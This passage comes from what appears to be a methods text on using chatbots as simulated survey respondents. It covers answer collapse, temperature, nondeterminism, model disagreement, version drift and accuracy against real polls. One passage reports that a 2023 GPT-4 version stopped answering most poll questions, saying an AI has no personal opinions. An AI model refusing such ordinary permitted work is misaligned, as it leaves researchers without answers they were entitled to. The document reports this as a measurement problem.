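A temperature of 1 is arguably the natural choice, because pre-training adjusts the scores so that the probabilities at this setting match how often each token came next in the training text. But those are frequencies in text, not in a population, and post-training then changes the probabilities.

Repeated runs of one prompt also vary for a different reason than answers in a human sample do. When 60% of a human sample approves of the president, the split comes from differences between people, most of whom would probably answer the same way tomorrow. Runs of one prompt differ because each is a random draw from the same set of scores. People who share a description still disagree, so a silicon sample needs these draws to be realistic. If 70% of middle-aged women in Ohio with a given education and income approve, a synthetic respondent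 with that description should approve in about 70% of runs.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether chatbots can give answers in the right proportions. They began with tasks where the prompt stated the correct spread. In one, they told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and made 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. All 200 answers were A. When they swapped the percentages, all 200 were B, so the model used the instruction only to pick the likelier answer. They tried six such spreads, and in each one a single answer made up more than 94% of the calls. A seventh task asked for the same number every time, and the model gave it in every call. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely, 78% of the answers were 42. When they forbade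 42, 52% of the answers were 37.

Turning up the temperature does not fix this, and the odds formula shows why. On the 70/30 task, the top option's score was 14.75 above the other's, which at a temperature of 1 means odds of about 2.5 million to one. The correct odds are 0.7/0.3, so the temperature would have to be

$$T = \frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17.$$

OpenAI's interface allowed a maximum temperature of 2, where the odds are still about 1,600 to one. At 17, many irrelevant tokens would also become likely, and the model would produce mostly nonsense. The gap was smaller on some tasks, but even the smallest gap, 3.75, would require a temperature of about 7.

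These tasks may be a harsher test than a survey, because stating the percentages in the prompt widened the gap from 6.5 to 14.75. Jang and colleagues therefore also used 100 questions from Pew surveys, with 100 personas built from six demographic facts. To see how much each persona's answers varied, they ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. The answer was the same all 50 times in 57 combinations, and more than 90% of the calls gave the same answer in 80.

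The total variation distance measures the resulting error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. The silicon sample's distance from Pew's human results averaged 0.46, and drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not reduce it (0.48). On a subset of 13 questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 cut the distance only from 0.49 to 0.46. Temperature thus has little effect on questions where the model has collapsed onto one answer, and a large effect where its top scores are close together. An analyst could tell which case applies by running the same prompt at two or three temperatures.

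Post-training seems to make the collapse worse. Jang and colleagues compared versions of three families of small open-weight models from before and after post-training. The average distance from the stated targets was about 0.2 before, and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 after. The comparison is imperfect because they had to include worked examples in the prompt for the earlier versions. But when they kept the prompt fixed and blended the two sets of weights in different proportions, the error grew with the share of post-trained weights. Extra training on ordinary text and code did not increase the error.

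Some newer models collapse less. GPT-5.4 gave its most common random number, 73, in only 11% of calls, and gave its top answer on the 70/30 task 77% of the time, which is close to 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, answered 47 all 200 times. Collapse varies a good deal between models, so a team would have to test for it on the model it plans to use.

### Asking for the distribution instead

Models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the percentages for their artificial targets, or to list 20 answers in one reply, the average distance was 0.03, compared with 0.43 or more for every method that asked for one answer at a time. When the list had only one answer, the collapse returned in full. On the Pew questions, they asked the model once, without a persona, what share of the population would choose each option, which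 cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.22. Describing also beat sampling on the 25 questions that the model described worst, by 0.34 to 0.49. These results fit Ahnert and colleagues' finding that asking for percentages best matched the answers within groups.

A distance of 0.22 still means that 22 of every 100 answers are in the wrong place. Describing also removes the respondents and makes the chatbot an authority that estimates the result of a poll nobody has taken. Pew had already published the results of these questions, so some of the accuracy could come from memory. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a description in advance for a population without human data.

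Some studies need an answer from each synthetic respondent, for instance to simulate people talking to each other. For these, Jang and colleagues propose randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt on each call, which gives 36 possible combinations. The wording effects that are a problem with single prompts then add variety to the answers. This method reduced the distance by 21%, to 0.36, at no extra cost.

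Two checks suggest that the gain was more than noise, even though almost any added variety would improve a collapsed sample. Random changes to spaces and punctuation achieved only 13% of the gain. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also came closer to the real gaps in Pew's data, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. The method only partly fixes the sample, since more than a third of the answers are still in the wrong place.

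### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting the software takes the token with the highest score. Researchers often choose zero hoping to get the same answer every time, but they often still get different answers.

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this variation to changes in how many requests a server processes at once. The usual explanation had been that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users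 in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, the tokens' scores can change slightly with traffic. This hardly ever matters unless the top two tokens are almost tied, in which case the model can pick a different one and the rest of the text then follows from it.

The company, an AI developer, sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*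 (2025) reports that the fix made SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, about 34% slower on average. Only researchers who run the model themselves, or whose provider has installed the fix, can use it.

Rounding differences probably cause little variation in a one-word survey answer, because they have only one token to affect. Models that reason before they answer are more susceptible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in the reasoning can grow into different chains of thought, and that the number and version of the graphics chips also matter.

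Perfect repeatability would not make the answer more accurate. At temperature zero, a model that leans 55 to 45 towards disapproval gives "disapprove" every time, so the data don't show how close the split was.

### Models without a temperature setting

Many researchers can no longer choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it from requests, and some values produce an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so nobody can set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a temperature if the user turns reasoning off.

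OpenAI removes access to token probabilities under the same conditions. Researchers then cannot read a survey answer from the first token's probabilities, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or measure the gap between the top two scores, as Jang and colleagues did. Users can instead set the amount of reasoning, which Anthropic calls effort. Its default is high on Claude Fable 5.2 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a researcher who switches between them without setting it changes both the model and the effort level.

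The model may also never have used the temperature reported in a paper's methods section. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting in requests to Claude Opus 4.7. Such models still give different answers from run to run, but researchers cannot adjust how much the answers vary or repeat an older study at its original temperature. Researchers can avoid this problem by running open-weight models on their own machines.

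### How many runs are enough?

If the runs are independent, the standard error of their average, which is the typical distance between that average and the one that endless runs would give, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single answers and $n$ is the number of runs. Cutting the error in half takes four times as many runs. For a yes-or-no answer, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a model that answers "disapprove" with probability 0.55 has a standard error of 16 points after 10 runs and 5 points after 100.

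Researchers usually want to compare several averages, and then the right number of runs depends on how different they are. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, developed a protocol for this from studies that asked chatbots to recommend brands. The name compares a repeated prompt to a die that one rolls many times to find out whether it is fair. The quantity of interest was simply how many brands an answer named. The protocol scores reliability as

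$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/n}.$$

A cell is one prompt put to one model. $\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}$ is the variance between the cells' true averages, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs within a cell. $G$ ranges from 0, when the differences between the measured averages are all due to chance, to 1, when they are all real.

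In a study of 250 different questions and three models, the variance on a logarithmic scale was 0.414 between cells and 0.080 between runs. Reliability was 0.84 with a single run and 0.96 with five. Another study gave Gemini five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts. The variance between runs was almost the same, at 0.082, but the variance between cells was only 0.006, so reliability with five runs was 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52).

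Setting $G$ to 0.80, a common threshold, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 4 \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}.$$

Żatuchin recommends estimating the two variances from a pilot of about 10 runs and then applying this rule. The rule gives one run for the 250 questions and 56 for the gift question, though the second figure is so uncertain that the data put no upper limit on it. Detecting a difference between two particular prompts takes more runs than ranking many varied ones. In simulations with five runs of each prompt, a standard test detected even a large difference in only 15% to 19% of cases. Detecting it in 80% of cases took 15 to 25 runs.

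The paper's history is a reason for some caution. Its first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, ranging from 5 to 7 for exploratory work to 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin withdrew these recommendations after finding that the analysis code had replaced the real data with synthetic data. Żatuchin is also affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product using the method. The rule itself has better support, because it comes from classical measurement theory and Żatuchin tested it on three datasets collected by other teams. In one, ChatGPT took the Political Compass Test 100 times. Across the three datasets, estimates from 10 runs were within 0.05 of the directly measured reliability in 37 of 39 cases, including all ten forecasts for averages of 20 or 50 rounds, which came from the Political Compass data. In another dataset, five models repeated benchmark tasks at temperature zero,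 and every model varied between runs on every task, but too little to affect reliability much.

Żatuchin separates the randomness of sampling from variation due to the phrasing, the model, and changes in the model over time, and repeating one prompt averages out only the first. With $m$ paraphrases and $n$ runs of each, the random error in the overall average is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{mn}},$$

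so a larger $n$ shrinks only the second term. This is why Helm and Priebe did better with many paraphrases and few repeats than the reverse.

More runs do nothing at all about bias. Suppose that the model answers "disapprove" 55% of the time and the true figure for the public is 47%:

| Runs | Standard error (points) | Typical distance from the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
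| 1,000 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

After the first few hundred runs, almost all of the remaining error is the 8 points of bias. Collapse is the extreme case. In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o gave the same answer 200 times, so the calculated standard error would be zero, but the result was 30 points off.

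## Does the number survive a change of model?

The 8-point bias in the last example is specific to one model. Another model has its own bias, so an analyst who changes models swaps one error for another of unknown size. The model can change in three ways. Two researchers may pick models from different companies in the same week. One researcher may move from a company's old model to its successor. Or the company may alter a product while the researcher keeps asking it the same question under the same name.

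### Why two models answer differently

Companies train their models on different text and stop collecting it on different dates, so one model's training data may cover a scandal that another's does not. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that post-training requires a developer to write rules on which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion and when to refuse, and that human raters apply those rules with their own judgment. A consumer product adds a system prompt (hidden instructions that precede the user's question), filters that block a request or alter a reply, and often a web search. Outsiders usually can't tell which layer produced an answer.

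Two companies' products can differ in all of these respects. A company's new version usually has a later cutoff date and new post-training. Almost anything may also have changed in a product that keeps the same name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers update weights, safety policies and server software without changing the address that a researcher's program calls. If the product searches the web, its answers can change even when the company has changed nothing.

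### Seven models read the same transcripts

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, give the fullest account of disagreement between companies' models. They used the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls held in 2024 by large American companies in the S&P 500. On these calls, managers discuss their company's results and answer analysts' questions. Seven models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored every transcript on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty, political risk and integrity. All seven received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and ran at temperature zero without web access.

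For each measure and each pair of models, Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models put the calls in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.52, with sentiment at 0.85 and integrity at 0.32. They also split the variance of the scores into three parts. On average, 34% came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models scoring everything higher than others did, and 32% from individual models scoring particular calls unusually high or low. The first part was 74% for sentiment and 13% for integrity.

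Some of the disagreement was over what counts as political risk. On a Best Buy call in November 2024, managers talked about import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but gave 0.00. Over the whole sample, Anthropic's model and Qwen scored more than 99% of calls at exactly zero on this measure, while the other five models found some political risk in 12% to 42% of them.

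A precise rule did not help either. One measure told the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. It had the worst agreement, with a correlation of 0.23. The median item count ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and the models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true length to more than double. When the researchers used the true word count instead, the correlation rose to 0.47. Analysts should use ordinary software for this kind of arithmetic.

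The choice of model also changed what a researcher would conclude. Boustanifar and Mansouri related each model's scores to the company's stock return around the call, keeping everything else the same. For climate risk, the coefficients ran from −0.4 to +0.2, and only Qwen's was statistically significant. For management clarity, significance also depended on a single provider. Sentiment and uncertainty kept their sign and significance with every model, though the effect size varied by up to 60%.

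Neither differences in training cutoff nor low confidence explained the disagreement between models. Pairs with distant cutoffs agreed as well as pairs with close ones, and agreement fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48, on calls where both models reported high confidence. Newer models agreed more, though still not fully. On 250 of the calls, agreement between OpenAI's and Google's 2026 models was 0.73 for management clarity and 0.61 for the counting task, up from 0.68 and 0.37 for the pair used before.

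The average of all seven models' scores ranked the calls reliably, by the usual threshold of 0.80, on ten of the 13 measures, but its absolute scores were reliable on only five. A model that scores every call 10 points too high doesn't change the ranking, but it does raise the average, and a different set of seven models would shift the average by a different amount.

### What carries over to opinion and reputation

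An average over several models is more likely to hold up for a ranking, such as a list of the most admired insurers, than for a level, such as the president's approval rating. Scoring a transcript is also easier in one respect than estimating public opinion, because every model has the same evidence, whereas opinion estimates depend on each model's own training or search results. Cutoff dates made no difference to the transcript scores, but they could matter a good deal for opinion estimates. The 34% figure does not carry over to other tasks, given how much it varied among 13 measures of the same calls.

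*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* reports a similar result on a more open-ended task. Three leading models rated how exposed different jobs are to AI, using the same instructions. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57%. An estimated effect on American counties ranged from clearly negative to slightly positive, depending on which model did the rating.

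Coarse judgments seem to change less from model to model. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had Mistral, Gemini and three Claude configurations score the long-term effect of 40 actions by the last four American administrations, from −5 to +5. Each did this twice a day for 30 days through its ordinary chat interface. All five put the administrations in the same order, with positive averages for Obama and Biden and negative ones for both Trump terms. When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only 4.3% of comparisons.

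The scores themselves varied more. Different configurations usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, whereas two runs of the same configuration differed by 0.27 to 0.55. Three of the five configurations came from one company, and Claude Opus 5 helped to choose the 40 actions, so their agreement probably overstates how much chatbots in general agree. As Vasilyev says, the agreement also doesn't show that the judgments are right, since models trained on similar text may share errors.

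Even the sign of the score can change when the comparison includes models from more companies. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that this average was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### New versions of the same model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known demonstration of drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on identical prompts, including 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March but 22.1% in June, when it tended to reply that an AI has no personal opinions. An index built on its answers would have lost three quarters of its data in three months. GPT-3.5 still answered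 nearly everything, but 27% of its answers had changed. Chance explains only a small part of that change, since running one version twice changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Bisbee and colleagues found that the output of an unchanged prompt shifted over a similar three-month period.

Drift can also affect the format of answers. The share of GPT-4's computer programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed these marks, 70% of the June programs were correct, a higher share than in March. Software that expects only a number from a chatbot can fail for the same reason, and an analyst might mistake the missing values for refusals.

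These models are long out of date, but newer ones drift too. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), researchers simulated groups of ten people discussing a topic and recorded each group's final opinion on a scale from −1 to +1. On whether a four-day week should become the norm, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended at 0.21 and its newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.13, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended at 0.12 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.25. On the study's main topic, the results moved in the same directions by larger amounts, with OpenAI's falling from 0.34 to 0.12 and Anthropic's rising from 0.08 to 0.36. The exact figures for the four-day week are uncertain because they come from only three to five simulations per model. But a firm that upgraded its Claude model could have reported growing enthusiasm while a firm that upgraded its OpenAI model reported a decline.

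Other recent changes look smaller. For *Changing Tunes*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions based on real regulatory changes every week for 36 weeks. Vasilyev summarises the result as a small drift to the right, often at the time of a new release, and more hedging.

A model's average answer can also stay the same while its answers to particular groups change. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly chosen political identity before asking about a topic such as abortion. The average position on abortion was about the same in Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. However, the newer version stopped adapting its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones. The scripted users described their own politics, whereas in a silicon sample the model plays the persona. Still, anyone who breaks a silicon sample down by party should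 check the subgroups as well as the overall average after an upgrade.

### Products that change without notice

When a chatbot's answer changes, a researcher needs to know whether the world changed or the model did. To help tell the two apart, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) included control questions in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. From July to November 2024, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day. The campaign could affect the answers to some questions, but the answers to the control questions should have stayed the same, so a shift in those pointed to a change in the model. They found both gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which coincided with announced updates while others had no known cause. The changes were mostly mild, but they appeared across many questions and persisted. Any chatbot-based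 index could include a few such control questions at little expense.

Monitoring is cheaper still when a provider reveals token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 model addresses at ten providers for more than four months, requesting a single token from each every hour and looking for lasting shifts in its probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. Two of the hosting companies said they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The technique does not work on models such as GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI withholds the probabilities.

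Vasilyev's daily scores show what unannounced changes do to evaluative answers in current products. Three episodes stood out in a single month:

| Product | What users could see | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, six days | Asked for its training cutoff, it answered August 2026 instead of January | Comments 16% longer; proposed reforms rated as less beneficial and less contested |
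| Claude Opus 5, five days | Nothing | Share of zero scores rose from at most 2.5% to 8% or 14%, depending on the effort setting |
| Mistral, from 27 September | A renamed menu option, then a missing one | Average size of scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5; confidence fell by about 1 point out of 5 |

Vasilyev could not establish what caused the Opus episode, which ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Mistral had moved the account to a new version of its product, and the scores stayed at the new level for the rest of the month. For the other products, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot on any single day. Vasilyev identified these episodes only after collecting the data and could easily have missed smaller ones.

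Official documents do not settle whether a result holds when the model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a company's published evaluations may not be the one its customers are using.

### An error budget

Adding a term for differences between models to the formula for paraphrases and runs gives an error budget, which covers wording, model and chance together. With $P$ paraphrases, $M$ models and $R$ runs of every combination, the standard error of the overall average is roughly

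$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{PMR}}.$$

Suppose that on a 100-point scale the variance is 16 between prompts, 25 between models and 9 between runs. An analyst who uses one prompt, one model and 900 runs will calculate a standard error from the runs alone, which is $\sqrt{9/900} = 0.1$ points. The full formula gives $\sqrt{16 + 25 + 0.01} = 6.4$. The published margin of error would be 64 times too small. Other designs compare as follows:

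| Prompts | Models | Runs of each combination | Total answers | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 900 | 900 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 90 | 900 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 180 | 900 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 2.6 |

Fifty answers spread across prompts and models give as precise an estimate as a thousand, and a much more precise one than 900 answers from one prompt and one model. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between models. With five models, the standard error would be 2.2 points even with unlimited paraphrases of the prompt, and reducing it to 1 point would take 25 models. Few analysts could find 25 models developed independently by different companies.

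The formula assumes that a paraphrase has the same effect on every model, but the effect of Huang and Lee's formal prompt differed between models. Adding a variance of 10 to account for such differences would raise the error of the one-prompt, one-model design to 7.1 and leave the error of the design with 50 combinations at 2.6.

A more serious gap is that the budget covers only errors that differ between models. If all five learned from the same unrepresentative text, they will share a bias that averaging can't reveal. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the seven models agreed closely on sentiment, yet their average correlated at only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. Word counts can be wrong too, but the result shows that models can agree with one another and still disagree with an established measure.

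The budget includes the 25 only if the number is supposed to describe the public, rather than just what ChatGPT tells people.

### Linking a series across versions

Opinion trackers mostly sell trends, and a new model version interrupts them. Suppose a monthly index was 46 in January, 47 in February and 47 in March, all from one model. In April the analyst switches to its successor and gets 53. The 6-point rise may reflect a shift in public opinion or the change of model.

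Running both versions in April, on the same prompts, helps to separate the two. If the old model gives 48 and the new one 53, the gap between instruments is 5 points, and the analyst can subtract it from every later reading:

$$\text{linked value} = \text{new reading} - (\text{new reading in April} - \text{old reading in April}).$$

The April reading then becomes 48, and a May reading of 54 becomes 49. Using the same paraphrases for both models matters because any effect that a phrase has on both cancels out.

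The method assumes that the gap stays at 5, but the gap may change if the new model responds more strongly to news or spreads its answers more widely. An overlap of several weeks and many questions is therefore safer than a single comparison. Each link also adds its own error. If each link has a standard error of 1 point, nine successive links have a combined standard error of 3 points.

Without web search, a fixed model always gives the same distribution of answers to the same prompt. An index of public opinion built on it therefore cannot track changes in opinion unless someone replaces the model or adds new documents to the prompt. If no documents are added, a new model's later training cutoff is the only source of fresh information, though it also makes the two models harder to compare. Suppose a scandal in February damaged the president and only the new model's training data covers it.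 Part of the gap between the two models' answers in April then reflects a real change in opinion, and subtracting the gap removes the change the index is meant to detect. Text coding avoids this problem because an old model can code new texts.

Scores from two versions of a model can be linked only while both are running. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) describes how companies regularly retire the commercial models that researchers use to label text. Timoneda's comparison of two Grok versions can't be repeated because Grok 3 is no longer available. An unannounced change leaves no overlap between versions. Vasilyev couldn't return to the old Mistral model after the account had moved to the new one, so the September and October scores are best treated as two separate series.

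### What a study has to archive

Political scientists have debated these problems mainly in work on text coding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, distinguish three tests that people often confuse. A result is replicable if the same data and model produce it again, reproducible if the same model produces similar findings on new data, and robust if other reasonable models or prompts produce similar findings on the same data.

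In a 2024 paper, Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling re-ran the same labelling tasks over several months and across several models. The labels varied enough to change later statistical results. The researchers concluded that commercial models are a poor basis for replication, since nobody can regenerate the output exactly and the model may disappear. Human crowd workers varied less from round to round than most of the models did, but an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less than the crowd workers.

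Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but object that the comparison sets several models against a single pool of workers, when several pools with different training might have varied as much. Because exact repetition isn't possible, they propose counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. The original study would then have to publish enough runs to show that distribution.

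Open weights are the best protection if the researcher also controls the computer that runs the model. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, which sends a request for one model to any of several hosting companies. They found that open weights and a temperature of zero were not enough to make the classifications reproducible.

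Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to publish their code, prompts, codebooks, training data and trained models. Boustanifar and Mansouri add the exact model version, the reason for choosing it, and a check against a second provider. For a chatbot-based index, the archive also needs the date and time of every run, the host, the sampling or effort settings, any system prompt, and the pages that a web search returned. Above all, it needs every answer, including refusals, as it was before software converted it to a number.

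The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, notes that researchers usually cannot find out what a chatbot was telling people last month, and recommends that institutions record answers daily or weekly on a wide range of topics. If the raw answers are archived, a critic can at least recode the refusals, reweight the personas or test a different way of reading the replies, even after the company has switched the model off.

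## Do simulated respondents reproduce public opinion?

A silicon sample could give the same result across all question wordings and models and still misrepresent public opinion. Checking its accuracy requires human answers to the same questions. Researchers have made this comparison many times, mostly with American political surveys, and found that accuracy depends on the questions they ask and how finely they divide the population.

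### The argument for simulating people

The method owes much of its popularity to *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to imitate respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. People who write text on the internet are not a representative sample of the public. But Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model learns from many kinds of people and does not hold a single average opinion, so describing a person in the prompt can steer it towards the attitudes of similar people. They called the degree to which this works a model's algorithmic fidelity.

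The reasoning is easier to see in a formula. The share of the public that gives answer $v$ is

$$P(v) = \sum_b P(v \mid b)\,P(b),$$

where $b$ is a type of person, $P(b)$ is that type's share of the population, and $P(v \mid b)$ is the share of that type who give the answer. The researcher takes $P(b)$ from a census or a survey, so an excess of graduates in the training text does no harm in itself. The model supplies only $P(v \mid b)$. That is still a lot to ask. Retired men in rural Ohio who write about politics online probably differ from retired men in rural Ohio who don't, and the description in the prompt is the same for both.

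In Argyle and colleagues' best-known result, GPT-3 predicted each ANES respondent's presidential vote from a short description of that person. According to *synthetic respondents*, an online review of this literature, the correlation between simulated and real votes was between 0.90 and 0.94 over three election years, but the method failed for independents. Both findings make sense if the predictions depend mostly on party. A rule that assigned every Democrat's vote to the Democratic candidate and every Republican's to the Republican would also correlate highly with real votes, but it could not predict independents' votes. Success on vote choice is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate opinions that party doesn't determine.

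### Early doubts

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and the mismatch persisted when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a particular group. Some of the mismatch may have come from reading the models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, a method that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later showed to be unreliable.

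Bisbee and colleagues tested the idea more fully in 2023. They described 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, generated 30 synthetic copies of each, and had every copy rate 16 groups, such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The synthetic averages put the groups in roughly the right order, and each fell within one standard deviation of the human average, although that is a loose test when individual ratings vary so much. But the synthetic ratings varied less than the human ones, and synthetic partisans rated the other side lower than real partisans did, often by 10 to 20 points.

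Too little variation can mislead a researcher who uses a silicon sample only to plan a human survey. Suppose the survey is meant to show that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party has changed since 2012, when it averaged 47.4 points. The number of respondents it needs is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 2.33)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the change to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap. (The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 99% chance of detecting the change.) The human data gave a change of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 31.4, so the survey needs about 300 people. ChatGPT's data gave 12.5 and 16.1, which works out at about 30, or 33 in Bisbee and colleagues' more exact calculation. A survey of 33 real people would detect the real change only about 30% of the time.

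Bisbee and colleagues also regressed the ratings on personal characteristics such as age, race and party. Of the coefficients from the synthetic data, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those that differed had the wrong sign. The study used an early ChatGPT model whose answers to the same prompt changed within three months, so later researchers could reasonably hope that better models would match the human data more closely.

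### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight has published a detailed series of tests on newer models. It sells surveys of human respondents, so it gains if synthetic ones look bad. But it publishes its methods, and some of its results favour synthetic respondents.

In the 2025 test of 1,500 synthetic respondents, the error on Trump's approval rating ranged from 4 points per answer option for the best OpenAI model to 23 for the worst, according to Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*. The best was GPT-4o-mini, and these are its results next to those of the real poll:

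| Question and answer | Real respondents | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: approve | 42% | 39% |
| Trump: disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Trump: don't know | 3% | 0% |
| Zoning: limit local rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Zoning: keep local rules | 43% | 41% |
| Zoning: don't know | 29% | 0% |

Although the average error was 4 points, the synthetic poll still put Trump's net approval (approval minus disapproval) at −21, compared with −13 in the real poll, which would be a big difference in a news story. The 4-point figure probably also understates the typical error, because Morris identified GPT-4o-mini as the best model by comparing several with the real results. Two newer models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse. Adding 50 real people's answers to the prompt as examples raised the error to 6 points.

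The zoning question was about a housing proposal that became prominent after the model's training data ended. The simulated respondents backed a policy that the real public opposed, and the model missed the 29% who had no opinion. The error averaged about 21 points across the three options.

Adding more information about each person did not reliably improve the estimates. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* added voting records and each person's view of Trump's tariffs, and switched to GPT-5. The estimate of the congressional vote got better, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse. On 52 questions about subjects such as health care, education and technology, GPT-5.2 missed by an average of 14.5 points per option. Morris and Leff's *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* reports an average error of 19.8 points on consumer questions, with large overestimates of heavy coffee drinking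 and brand purchases.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (June 2026) tried to build the strongest silicon sample they could, a system called THESEUS. It starts with the age, sex, race, education, income and location of 1,000 real but anonymous adults from the American Community Survey. Because that survey does not ask about politics, statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then uses the whole profile to estimate the probability that the person would choose each answer to 16 questions. The researchers weight the results to match the population, as in an ordinary poll.

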